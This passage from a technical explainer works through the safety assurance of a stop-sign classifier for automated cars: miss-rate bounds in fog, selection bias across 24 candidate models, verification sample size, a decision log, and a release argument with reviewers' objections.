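(0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) ≈ 4.5%.

B's upper bound on the miss rate, calculated the same way, is also about 4.5%. B had seemed to pass by half a percentage point, but the allowance for thick fog uses up all of that margin.

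The expert estimate of *q* is the weakest part of this method. Kläs and colleagues say that a team can rarely derive it from statistics alone, and they recommend pessimistic estimates. If *q* were actually 1% instead of 0.5%, the limit on *p* would fall to 4.0% and B would no longer meet it, so better data on visibility could matter as much as a better model.

A system can also try to detect departures from the domain while the car is driving. Kläs and colleagues doubt that a team can quantify the detection rate of a program that looks for unusual images, again because there is no representative sample of inputs outside the domain. A location check is easier to quantify. For fog, the company could test a visibility sensor against measured visibility and include its detection rate in the bound.

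*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) clarifies what such a program should detect. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. Other inputs, such as a stop sign in fog lit by a low sun, are inside the domain but differ from anything in the training data. The value of *q* covers only the first kind. The company has to include the second kind in its test data, or *p* will be too low.

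### Why the chosen model needs a new test

The team scored 24 candidates on the 1,000 foggy images and chose B partly because of its result. If the models were equally good, as in the earlier calculations, the highest of the 24 scores would on average be about 1.1 points too high with independent errors, or about 0.4 points too high with a correlation of 0.9. Both figures are large compared with B's margin. The fog result is therefore weak evidence that B meets the requirement, though it is still a good reason to select B.

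The company therefore asks a separate group to collect verification data, including 3,000 new foggy images. The company can claim with 95% confidence that *p* is no more than 4.5% only if B misses at most 116 of the signs in these images. If B's true accuracy in fog is 96.5%, it has about an 87% chance of passing. With 1,000 images, the chance would be less than 50%. Fewer clear-weather images are needed, because B is 2.7 points above the clear-weather requirement.

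The group fixes the pass mark and the number of images before it scores B. It tells the developers only whether B passed, for the reasons given in the discussion of reuse budgets.

### Four kinds of evidence

A good verification result would still leave questions about conditions the images did not cover. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) recommends combining four kinds of evidence, because none is normally convincing alone.

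| Kind of evidence | Example for model B |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | The test on 3,000 new foggy images |
| Tests of particular weaknesses in the model | Misses by visibility and distance, and whether B misses the same sign in many frames in a row |
| Measures that work during operation | A visibility sensor that alerts the driver when the fog is too thick |
| Measures taken during design | Extra foggy training images and a lower limit on visibility |

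The second row can change how the team interprets the first, because long runs of misses are more dangerous than the same number of misses scattered across frames.

Burton's weakest assumption is that all this evidence together supports a reliable prediction. He says that nobody can perfectly characterise the inputs of a system as complex as an automated car, and that inferring its actual performance takes a "leap of faith". He wants the evidence to make that leap as small as possible, but his framework does not measure how large it still is.

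Records from cars in use can help, if they contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that count failures without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The car maker should therefore record misses and false alarms separately, along with the weather.

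Some failures are hard to identify afterwards. If a car brakes and no accident follows, the records may not show whether it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad describe using simulation to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, but the answer then depends on the simulation. They also note that successive decisions by the same car are only approximately independent.

### The completed log entry

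The team writes the following entry before the verification test, so that the result cannot influence its account of the choice.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Select model B for verification. Reject model A. |
| Candidates | 24 models: eight training recipes with three random seeds each. The log keeps the scores of all 24. |
| Uses of the internal test data | 24 scorings in three rounds. Developers saw the scores for each condition after every round and studied some of the missed signs. |
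| Signs found in clear weather (9,000 images) | A 99.0%, B 97.7%. Requirement: 95%. |
| Signs found in fog (1,000 images) | A 93.0%, B 96.5%. Requirement: 95%, set before training. |
| False alarms (20,000 images without a sign) | A 0.4%, B 0.6%. Requirement: below 1%. |
| Variation between seeds | The other two copies of each recipe scored within 0.4 points of A and B in fog. |
| Expected operating mix | 10% of trips in fog, from 40 foggy trips out of 400 (95% interval 7% to 13%). |
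| Departures from the domain | 0.5% of signs encountered in fog, estimated by three experts from visibility records. |
| Reason for the choice | B is the only one of the two that meets the fog requirement. A has the higher average, but the requirement applies to each condition. |
| Loss accepted | 1.3 points in clear weather, or about eight more missed signs per thousand at the expected mix. |
| Owner of that loss | The head of vehicle safety, who signed this entry. |
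| Known weakness of the evidence | The fog score helped to select B and may be too high. Nobody may quote it as proof that B meets the requirement. |
| What would reopen the decision | B fails verification; departures exceed 0.5%; the company removes fog from the domain; a new candidate meets both requirements with fewer misses; or field records show more than 5% of signs missed in fog. |

The owner should be someone with the authority to delay the release. A developer can measure the 1.3-point loss, but the company has to decide whether customers should bear it.

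The entry also includes false alarms because a team can raise the share of signs found by making the classifier report signs more readily. Without that row, a reader could not tell whether B had become better at recognising signs in fog or was just more likely to report them.

### The argument for releasing model B

The main claim is that B finds at least 95% of stop signs in clear weather and at least 95% in fog, on roads in the places where the company sells the car. It depends on the first three claims below. The fourth is about how good the choice of B was.

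| Claim | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B meets the requirement in each condition within the domain | The test images are independent and correctly labelled | Verification results, with at most 116 misses on 3,000 foggy images |
| 2. The verification data was unseen and suits the conditions of use | The records of fog on past trips also describe future trips | Access records, and a comparison of visibility in the images with visibility on the road |
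| 3. Fog outside the domain is rare enough | Experts have not underestimated the 0.5% | Visibility records and tests of the sensor |
| 4. B was a better choice than A | The fog requirement is justified | The log entry and the safety assessment behind the requirement |

The second claim combines two claims that are separate in AMLAS, so each needs its own evidence. Until the verification results are available, the argument supports choosing model B but not releasing it.

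A reviewer might raise several objections.

The company could instead release A and exclude fog from the operating domain. This is a serious alternative, and A would be the better model for such a car. But the company would then have to ensure that the system hands over to the driver whenever fog appears, which would happen on about one in ten of its customers' trips. The company decided that this would make the product much less useful. If it changes its mind, it must record a new decision in the log.

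The car could instead use A in clear weather and B in fog, which in theory beats using either model alone. If a fog sensor chose correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the models' mistakes, the combination would find 98.9% of signs in clear weather and 96.3% in fog. However, the sensor might fail on exactly the foggy scenes that A cannot handle. In the worst case, the car would miss all of the 5% of foggy signs that it wrongly passed to A, and its score in fog could fall to 91.5%. The company may develop this option, but it has to test the whole combination first.

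The 95% requirement need not be arbitrary, even though a car sees each sign in many frames and can miss it in some of them, because a safety assessment can derive such a figure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs on the ground. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of them. It is allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most two out of 10,000 cases. If the images are independent, a detection rate of about 88% per image is enough, and Pai sets the requirement at 90%.

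Both A and B would easily pass that requirement in fog if misses in different frames were independent. But fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. In the extreme case where the classifier gets either all 12 frames of a sign right or all 12 wrong, A would fail to confirm 7% of signs in fog and B 3.5%. The company's safety engineers should measure how misses cluster and use the result to check their 95% figure. If the misses are nearly independent, the requirement may be stricter than necessary, and the case for B over A is much weaker.

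The 3,000 foggy images could come from only a few foggy days, and the verification group has to prevent this when it collects them. Suppose it took 100 images on each of 30 days, and the errors on images from the same day had a correlation of 0.02. The 3,000 images would then give only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones, and the limit of 116 misses would be too high. With ten images from each of 300 combinations of day and place, they would give as much information as about 2,500 independent ones. The group should record the date and place of every image and adjust the pass mark before it scores B.
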